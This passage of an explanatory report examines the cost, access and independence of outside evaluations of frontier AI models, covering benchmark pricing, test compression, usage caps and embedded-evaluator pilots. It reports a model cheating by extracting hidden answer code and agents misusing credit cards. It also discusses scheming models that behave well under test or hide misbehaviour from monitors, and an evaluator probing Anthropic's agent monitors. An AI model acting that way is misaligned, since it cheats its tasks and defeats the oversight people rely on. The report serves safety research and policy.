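Kapoor and colleagues also found that spending more on reasoning often did not improve accuracy. They compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases include ties.

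This is weak evidence that outsiders can do without expensive runs. A fair coin flipped 36 times would land heads at least 21 times about 20% of the time, and most of the scores come from single runs. HAL also tested only small amounts of extra reasoning, since "high" effort for the Anthropic models meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

ARC Prize observed that accuracy rose and efficiency fell as developers of the major reasoning systems combined more ways of using test-time compute. Claude Fable 5.1 fits both findings. On version 5.0 of the index, it scores 38 at low effort, 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. Skipping max would not have lowered the model's best score, but a tester who could afford only low effort would have underrated it by 12 points.

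In HAL's comparisons between agents, the more expensive run sometimes scored lower. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40 percent for $1,577 in one harness, while GPT-5 scored 42 percent for $171 in another. The GAIA run that cost over $2,800, which the coalition uses to show how expensive testing has become, scored 28.5 percent, while another agent scored 57.6 percent for $1,686. Newer models show a similar pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 clearly outscored Claude Fable 5 on long office projects and cost 20 percent less per task.

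A tester could therefore often save money without getting a worse result if it knew in advance which agent to choose, but it usually has to pay to run both to find out. A cheaper model also doesn't help when the tester needs to evaluate one particular model. In June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 4 cents per index task and Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25, but testing DeepSeek's model doesn't show whether Anthropic's is safe.

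### Who manages to pay

Academics have paid similar amounts for evaluations before. In 2022 a Stanford center ran HELM, a large set of language tests, on 30 models. By the coalition's own account, API fees and computing cost roughly $100,000, two and a half times the cost of HAL. Testing one of those models, AI21's J1-Jumbo, cost $10,926, more than Artificial Analysis spent testing Claude Fable 5. These figures fit poorly with the coalition's claim that evaluation has only now crossed a cost threshold. However, researchers later found that they could shrink HELM a hundredfold and still rank the models in nearly the same order, whereas agent tests are much harder to shrink.

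Some outsiders also pay for the repeated runs that the coalition thinks they can't afford. Epoch AI ran many models 8 to 16 times per benchmark, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute ran five long attempts at each task in its own tests, although the coalition lists government AI safety institutes among those who run out of money first. ARC Prize published its 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, several outside organizations tested it, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how refusals interfered with their tests.

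However, much of this work depends on outside funding. HAL had grants from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, support from two Princeton programs, and API credits from OpenAI, whose models it was testing. Artificial Analysis has private investors, including the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng. Artificial Analysis (2026) says in its post on Claude Fable 5 that it supported Anthropic by evaluating the model before release.

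Gundlach and colleagues think that high costs helped such private testing firms grow, and note that the firms withhold some of their data. If they are right, evaluation of the models has moved partly to the developers and partly to testers who can raise money. Some of those testers rely on the developers for credits or early access.

Evaluators also face obstacles other than price, and for HAL price may not have been the largest. Kapoor and colleagues list 12 practical hurdles. One is the price of the runs, another is developers' usage caps, and most of the rest are engineering problems, such as a logging bug that took months to fix and an API change that broke several harnesses. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. The $40,000 doesn't include the time of the paper's 31 authors.

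Before HAL, nobody had run any of its 12 model configurations on AssistantBench, a test of web assistants. One of them used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 10 cents per million input tokens, so the price of inference can't explain why it hadn't been tested.

Time may limit evaluation even for those with money. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told a conference panel that models would soon be able to work for weeks, so evaluating one could eventually take longer than training it, The Information reported. That would slow developers as well as outsiders.

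### Tests that cost stopped or cut short

The coalition says that many evaluators are already priced out, but it doesn't name any. The clearest documented case is in HAL. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as the entire study. They used the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. The estimate probably covers several runs, since the project had two harnesses for that benchmark and two effort levels for that model. In its table, the coalition describes HAL's $40,000 as covering all 81 pairings of model and benchmark, but HAL has no result for Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web.

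Cost also kept the HAL team from repeating most of its evaluations and from testing whether the errors in its logs had caused the agents to fail. That test would have required restarting each agent from the point of the error with the mistake corrected, which was beyond the team's computing budget.

ARC Prize decided against retesting six models because of the cost. OpenAI released a reduced version of PaperBench that costs about $4,200 because, according to the coalition, many groups couldn't afford the full version. HAL has also paused evaluations of new models. The coalition says the project wants to work on reliability, which costs money, but doesn't say that HAL ran out of funds.

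These cases are few, and most of the known cuts left a published study without a model, a set of repeats or an updated score. Such gaps do real damage, especially the lack of repeats, but they do not prevent outsiders from checking frontier models altogether. The cases may also understate the problem, because a group that cannot afford to start a study has nothing to publish. Neither the coalition nor Gundlach and colleagues surveyed evaluators about tests they had planned and then dropped, so the number of such studies is unknown.

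## The view that falling prices and cheaper tests will solve the problem

When ARC Prize published the o3 preview's results in December 2024, it expected the cost of such performance to fall dramatically over the following months and years, and told readers to plan for AI that could soon compete with human work. Optimists about outside testing argue from the same trend that if a result that costs thousands of dollars today will soon cost a few dollars, outsiders only have to wait. In the meantime, they say, outsiders can save money by testing models on fewer questions or by reusing results that someone else has paid for.

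### How fast the price of a given score falls

The most quoted figures come from a 2025 study by Epoch AI. Epoch took a score that a well-known model had reached, such as GPT-4's 33 percent on GPQA-Diamond, and found the cheapest model at each later date that scored at least as high. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices to estimate the yearly rate of decline. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, with input weighted three times as heavily as output. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score at 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted decline for that score was 40-fold per year. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold.

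The upper end of that range is weakly supported. The fastest declines began after January 2024, so they cover short periods, and Epoch AI accepted trends based on as few as four prices. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA-Diamond fell 33-fold in under eight months, from $6 to 18 cents, which Epoch AI's method converted to an annual rate of 400-fold. Epoch AI was unsure that the fastest declines would continue. It also excluded reasoning models, whose testing costs worry people most, because they use so many tokens that the price per token is misleading.

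Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline, 5- to 10-fold per year, partly because they measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. Their measure therefore includes the full cost of a reasoning model's long answers. For each benchmark, they fitted an equation that predicts the logarithm of cost from score and date, and the date term gives the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score. Their main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

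| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at the same score | 90 percent interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

A factor below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the SWE-bench Verified data are compatible with no fall in costs. This matters because SWE-bench Verified is the only agent test of the three, and agent tests are the ones that strain outsiders' budgets.

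Other results in the paper support the optimistic view. Costs fell fastest for the best scores, dropping 31-fold per year in the top score band on GPQA-Diamond compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Better algorithms seem to be the largest single cause, cutting costs about threefold per year, and they are a stronger reason to expect further declines than a price war would be.

Token prices within one class of model fall much more slowly, though. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimated that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fall 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best current model has been rising, so falling prices don't help a tester who always wants that model.

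### What it cost to match the o3 preview

Six months after the o3 preview was tested on ARC-AGI-1, no model on sale had reached either of its two scores. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported that the released o3 scored 60.8 percent at 50 cents. Later in 2025, The Decoder reported scores of about 68 percent for Grok 4 at roughly $1 and 65.7 percent for GPT-5 at 51 cents.

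Google's Gemini 3 models caught up in November 2025. A forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), gives their scores and a presumed cost for the stronger model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, gives the figures for the next three models in the table.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
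| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | about $44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
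| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | $0.67 |

The cost of matching the higher score fell about 390-fold in one year and 6,800-fold in eighteen months. Vahdati and colleagues caution that most of the first year's fall probably came from running fewer attempts in parallel rather than from more efficient reasoning. The preview's last 12 points had cost 170 times as much as everything before them, so any model that could reach the higher score in a few attempts would look cheap by comparison. Measuring the fall at the lower score avoids much of this problem, and the cost of almost exactly matching that score fell 55-fold in eleven months.

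ARC Prize has also revised its estimate of the starting price, which is now $4,560. GPT-5.2 Pro was about 290 times cheaper than the preview at the first price ARC Prize used, and about 2,900 times cheaper at the second.

Testers save money whatever the reason costs fell. But developers can make the saving from dropping a thousand parallel attempts only once, so that year's fall in cost is a poor basis for a forecast. Some of the newer models may also have done better because the puzzle format was familiar. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning models still depend heavily on existing knowledge, which creates new ways for a benchmark to leak into training.

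### Asking fewer questions

A smaller test would let testers cut costs without waiting for prices to fall. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has about 14,000 questions. For a model that gets 70 percent right, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, which is more precise than most users need. The score on 100 randomly chosen questions would typically differ from the full score by about four points.

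Felipe Polo and colleagues got the error down to about two points with 100 questions that they chose more carefully. Their *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) borrows item response theory from educational testing. The theory describes each question by its difficulty *b* and its discrimination *a*, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

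P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a question with *a* = 2, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right half the time and a model one unit stronger is right 88 percent of the time, so the answer is useful evidence of which model is better. With *a* = 0.3, the stronger model is right only 57 percent of the time, and the question is nearly useless for telling the two apart.

Polo's team estimated these values from the answers of earlier models. They sorted the questions into 100 groups that models tend to answer in similar ways, and picked the most typical question from each group. A new model answers only those 100, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. Software can also use the answers to estimate the model's ability and predict how it would have done on the other 13,900 questions. This takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. *Fluid Language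 Model Benchmarking* (2025) chooses each question to suit the ability the model has shown so far, as some computerized school exams do.

Flash-HELM saves money by testing fewer models in detail, rather than by cutting questions for every model. All models take a small test first, and only those near the top get the detailed one. Suppose that testing 30 models in full costs $100,000, split evenly. A first pass on 1 percent of the questions costs $1,000, and testing the best three in full adds $10,000. The total is $11,000, about a ninth of the original cost, and the tester still has precise scores for the models that most people ask about.

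Flash-HELM shrank HELM a hundredfold, and Hugging Face reports that the ranking stayed nearly intact even when HELM was shrunk 200-fold. The Open LLM Leaderboard shrank from 29,000 examples to 180. The Anchor Points method ranked 87 model-prompt pairs using 1 to 30 examples.

### Why agent tests shrink so little

The best method that Hugging Face found for agent benchmarks cuts the cost only 2- to 3.5-fold. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had solved, and found that the rankings held up even with new harnesses and newer models. The idea is close to item response theory, since a task that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail does little to distinguish better agents from worse ones.

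Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50, and a 3.5-fold cut would leave 14. Each task is also a long run whose result can vary, so dropping tasks makes the score noisier when testers already want more repeats. A two- to 3.5-fold cut would lower the cost of the most expensive GAIA run from $2,829 to between about $800 and $1,400. Repeating the shortened run eight times would cost at least about $6,500, more than twice the price of the original single run.

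Benchmarks that require training can hardly be shrunk. The Well, a physics collection that needs 80 training runs per design, tests the trained model, and a tester can't judge that model from a tenth of the training. One way around this is to do the training in advance. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search for good network designs, used over 100 TPU-years (years of work by one of Google's AI chips) to train a large set of networks. Other researchers can now look up a result instead of training the network again, but only for designs in that set. Testers can also cap the computation, but then they measure what an agent does with little computation.

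### Rankings and rare behavior

Designers tested the methods behind these savings mainly by checking whether models kept the same ranking or about the same average score. Safety testers often want to know other things, such as how often a model does something dangerous.

Suppose a model gives dangerous help on one prompt in a thousand. A test with 14,000 prompts would catch this about 14 times, but a test with 100 prompts would have less than a 10 percent chance of catching it at all. Even a model that gave dangerous help ten times as often would have a 37 percent chance of giving none on the short test. The two models' average scores would differ by less than one percentage point, so a method for shortening tests can preserve average scores very well and still miss a tenfold difference in how often models give dangerous help.

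The way these methods choose questions makes this worse. *tinyBenchmarks* uses one question to represent a whole group, which works as long as models respond similarly to all the questions in the group. If only one odd wording triggers the dangerous answer, the test will probably skip it. Methods that look for the most informative questions avoid those with low discrimination, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* points out implies that even some strong models failed the question. Those failures are mostly noise to someone ranking models, but they could be what a safety researcher is looking for.

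Ndzomga's filter has a similar drawback. It removes tasks that almost no agent has solved, and a new dangerous capability would show up first on tasks like those. Flash-HELM uses the least compute on low-ranking models, but a model that is mediocre at most tasks can still be good at a harmful one.

Short tests suit someone choosing a model or a developer checking progress during training. A safety tester can use them to decide where to look first, but still has to pay for the longer search.

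### Paying once for the same run

Hugging Face's article argues that the field wastes money by repeating evaluations. A developer pays for a set of runs, an academic group pays to reproduce part of it, an auditor pays again to test the versions it cares about, and a journalist pays for a spot check. Most of them publish only a single accuracy figure, so the next group can't build on the work. Papers often omit the cost as well. Of 80 papers on ARC-AGI that Vahdati and colleagues examined, only nine reported both score and cost.

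The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever is a common format for evaluation results, which Jan Batzner and 47 co-authors described in a 2026 paper. The project specifies what a record should contain, checks that files comply, and converts logs from popular testing software such as HELM and Inspect AI. A public repository holds results from dozens of contributors. If one group pays $9,500 to run PaperBench and shares the full record, the next group can use it as a baseline and spend its own $9,500 on a variation.

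Hugging Face claims that using each expensive run twice would save more money than all the compression methods combined. This claim looks too strong for agent benchmarks, because using a run twice halves the cost and Ndzomga's filter saves at least as much. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks that require training, where compression saves almost nothing. A tester who used both methods could cut the cost of an agent benchmark 4- to 7-fold, because the two savings multiply.

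Shared logs are most useful for questions that the original testers didn't ask. The HAL team searched its agents' logs and found leaked answers and cases of agents misusing credit cards. With shared logs, an outsider could do the same without paying for any runs. But a log can't show what the model would have done with another prompt or a better harness, and a log from the developer whose claim is in doubt can't replace an independent check. Somebody also has to pay for the first run of each new model.

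### Cottier's reply

The main objection to the optimists concerns that first run. It comes from Ben Cottier, the lead author of Epoch AI's price study, who accepts that prices fall. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025), a short talk, describes two trends. Models do better the more their users spend on running them, and any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A new capability therefore appears first at a high price and reaches many people soon afterward.

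Cottier guessed that testing such capabilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars per year. If nobody pays, he argued, it will be hard to foresee large, imminent effects. Society would learn what a model can do around the time everyone can afford to use it.

As older ARC benchmarks become cheaper to run, the highest costs move to newer ones. In late 2025, when ARC-AGI-1 was becoming cheap, a special harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent and its cost per task from 81 cents to $31, according to Chollet and colleagues. A year later, Faisal reports, four competition teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with open-source systems that run offline. By then the highest costs were on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize recorded $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard harness.

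Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task at a cost of $5,000 per attempt, and the price of that level of performance falls tenfold each year. A tester who can afford $500 per attempt would have to wait one year, and a tester who can afford only $50 would have to wait two. Both would wait longer if the price fell more slowly.

| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | Time from $5,000 to $50 |
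|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 34 months |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 24 months |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, median | 14 months |
| 900-fold | Epoch AI, high end | 8 months |

Even eight months is a long time compared with how quickly models are now replaced. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by December. A group that waited for the price to fall would be studying a model that most customers had stopped using, while the newer models could do things that nobody outside the company had tested.

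The group might not even get the same model for $50. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the price of a closed model after release. Performance gets cheaper mainly because developers release other models that do as well for less. Testing a cheaper model will show, belatedly, whether AI can do the task at all, but it may provide no evidence about whether the original model deceived its users, even if both models have the same score.

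A high price gives some protection against casual misuse, as an optimist could point out, since few people will pay $5,000 for one attempt. It gives much less protection against a criminal group or a government, because an attacker needs far fewer attempts than a tester. Measuring the capability on 100 tasks with eight repeats each would cost a tester $4 million at the start and $40,000 after two years, while an attacker who needs one success might manage with $5,000 on the first day.

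Testing an expensive model early can show what cheaper models will soon be able to do. ARC Prize published its results for the o3 preview in December 2024, about a year before GPT-5.2 Pro did better for less than $12 per puzzle. The o3 preview run would cost $456,000 at the price ARC Prize now assumes. ARC Prize also needed OpenAI's permission to test the model, which OpenAI never sold.

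## The view that permission and access matter more than money

Some professional testers think the price of inference, whether high or falling, matters less than permission and access, because outsiders can buy only what the developer offers. The developer decides which models they may test, how early they may start and how much they may see.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers said that some of them had only days to study a model before its release, when they used to have weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model and hit the developer's traffic limit before they could finish a large evaluation. Good tests of security skills were also becoming too expensive to build, because bigger tests use more computation.

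Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that all three problems feel "downstream" of the fact that companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

Chan's explanation fits the short windows and the traffic limits well, since the developer sets both and could relax them, but it fits the cost of benchmarks less well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model had attempted a task, even with the developer's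 permission to test.

### How a usage cap works

When a developer limits use of a model by price, a tester with more money can run more tests. Under a usage cap, the tester pays the list price for each token up to the limit, or nothing if the developer donates the tokens. Beyond the limit, the tester can't buy more tokens at any price, so a larger grant wouldn't allow more tests.

Suppose a developer gives four groups five days with an unreleased model, over a shared connection that handles 2 million tokens per minute. If the groups split this capacity evenly and run continuously, each can use 3.6 billion tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, those tokens would cost about $21,000 if nine tenths of them were cached input. A group with a $500,000 grant could spend only that much of it on using the model during the five days.

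The UK AI Security Institute's SWE-Bench Pro test allowed up to 30 billion tokens for each model. Using all of them would take 42 days on a quarter of the imaginary connection. A group with the whole connection would need ten days, twice the length of the window. But on the quarter share, a group could generate 3,000 replies of a thousand tokens each in six minutes, enough to look for a behavior that appears once in a thousand replies. Caps restrict long agent tests the most, and these are also the most expensive tests, so outsiders can find it hard to tell whether money or permission stopped a particular test.

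A short access window also leaves testers little time to learn from mistakes. If each run takes a day, a tester with five days has at most four chances to notice a problem and try again. One such problem was the harness that held GPT-6 Astra back on ARC-AGI-3.

The shortage extends beyond small groups. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

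### What a customer cannot buy

A customer gets a finished model's replies, usually with its safeguards on and its reasoning hidden. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version as well as the final one, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering (METR, 2026). OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the harness and answered questions about its internal practices.

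A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had trouble estimating it for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness. For example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
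|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. A bigger budget would have narrowed the intervals without settling how to count the cheating. METR based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

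Some of METR's reassurance about the model's behavior also came from OpenAI, which told METR about incidents where its monitoring had caught the model misbehaving. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these problems would probably catch worse ones too. But it added that if a future model showed much less bad behavior, the model might have improved or might have learned to evade the monitors. METR argued that testing before release can't distinguish these two explanations, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

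Models that recognize tests create a similar problem. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned in May that a model capable of deception could behave well whenever it detected an evaluation. A tester with an unlimited budget might run such a model a million times and see only harmless replies. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, meaning access to the network's internal activity.

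Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine how a model was trained. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it meets two conditions. It must avoid visible misbehavior while its developer has effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to predict how it would act in other circumstances. A finished model might meet both conditions even though an earlier version met neither, if the tendency to scheme appeared during training and later training hid it.

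Apollo proposes three types of review, each of which needs material that no customer can buy.

| Review | What the evaluator sees | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Versions of the model saved during training, with their raw reasoning | A tendency that appeared and then dropped out of view |
| Data inspection | Training examples, practice environments, reward signals and the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the bad behavior |
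| Process review | A record of what the developer noticed and changed | Whether repeated fixes only removed the visible signs |

The simplest checkpoint evaluation needs little trust. The evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the transcripts. Data inspection is harder to arrange because it can expose valuable trade secrets. A developer can prevent a huge dataset from being copied by keeping it on its own machines, but that doesn't stop an evaluator from remembering a short algorithmic trick. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or a small slice of data between two checkpoints.

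These reviews could also reduce the time pressure on testing. Testing a finished model can delay its release, which gives the developer a reason to keep it brief. Apollo Research doesn't expect training reviews to slow releases, because they can run alongside training. It thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but is "very uncertain" about this. It also plans to carry out such reviews itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

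### The case for working inside the company

By September 2026, Apollo Research was asking for more than training records. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need the same access as employees. Testing shortly before release comes too late for models that a company has already used internally, perhaps for months. It also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. In a July post quoted by Axios, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had written that a smart misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests.

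The research group GovAI turned the idea into a detailed proposal in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Regulators already inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers on site.

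A developer may show evaluators more if they work on site, because it can supervise them, control what they take away and make them wait before joining a competitor. Evaluators on site can also ask the person who built a monitor how it works, and follow up a surprising result without negotiating a new agreement. But the visits take staff time from other work, and a developer may worry that evaluators will find something embarrassing or legally damaging.

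GovAI's paper lists seven questions to settle when embedding evaluators: what they examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. The answers determine whether embedding them is of much use. Someone who spends a week in the office reading selected files may learn less than a remote tester with good model access.

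### METR at Anthropic

According to Charnock and colleagues, the first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot that METR was running at the same time, on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

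In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. By mid-October it had given METR employee-level access to internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn, with very different access. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on October 20 but began before the new arrangement. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

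The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They could not establish that the models were aligned, and they considered Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and that outsiders could not have obtained by buying more tokens. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

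For the second review, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

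The two reviews examined different risks, so they don't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgment. The later review's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI first hosted embedded evaluators in July and August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days on site investigating a security incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

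On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

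METR is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample checkpoints, read training records and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, is to study what happens inside models. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

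In a pilot with OpenAI, the nonprofit research lab Transluce will check how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot's terms are far from what GovAI proposed.

| Design question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Transluce's pilot |
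|---|---|---|
| What evaluators examine | At least agent monitoring, agent permissions and model alignment | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| How they gather information | Access equal to that of staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| How long they stay | Continuously | Six weeks |
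| When they come | All year, with extra investigations after serious incidents | From early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Terms | Access rights, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | OpenAI approves the staff and provides devices and workspace |
| What they publish | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | A final report without non-public information that OpenAI redacts, and no results on internal-only models |
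| Where concerns go | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and government in extreme cases | OpenAI executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is known. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work at OpenAI for four months. They would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

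The disagreement is over how freely outside evaluators can investigate. Apollo's evaluators may approach only employees on a pre-approved list, and if any other employee contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it another way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

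By December 4 Apollo was publicly complaining about OpenAI's limits on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's research lead, as saying that OpenAI had confined the work to "one part of one model's training". If so, the evaluators may not be able to answer their questions about internal use, however long they stay. Nightingale's researchers also thought Apollo might not reach a definitive result.

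### Who pays for the computation

OpenAI pays for the compute in Transluce's pilot, and Transluce and its staff take no payment. Apollo's agreement includes the tools and compute for independent testing, according to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes. METR's terms mention agreed "resources" without giving an amount. It isn't clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Goodfire or METR for their work, or who pays for the compute METR uses at Anthropic.

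The two clear cases support the view that permission matters more than money. Once OpenAI had agreed to give the evaluators access, it was also willing to pay for their inference, which costs OpenAI less than the list price. An outside group might spend months raising money for the same tokens and still not get access to a raw chain of thought.

But deeper access gives evaluators more to test. A reliable search for a one-in-a-thousand behavior in long agent runs costs about $53,000 per model, so searching ten training checkpoints would cost $530,000. An evaluator with only $53,000 could make 300 runs on each checkpoint. If the behavior appeared in only one checkpoint, as it might if later training hid it, the evaluator would have about a 26 percent chance of seeing it, and so would probably miss it despite having access to all ten.

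A developer that donates compute therefore also influences how thorough the test is. None of the published terms quoted here gives a token budget, so readers can't yet judge how thorough the pilots can be. Readers could judge this if the final reports gave the number of runs and the evaluators' requests for more. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined.

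Evaluators who get free compute still need money for salaries. Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months of specialist work. If the developer pays for that work, the evaluator depends on the developer for income as well as access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for urgent work on other payment models, along with mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

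### Evaluators who depend on goodwill

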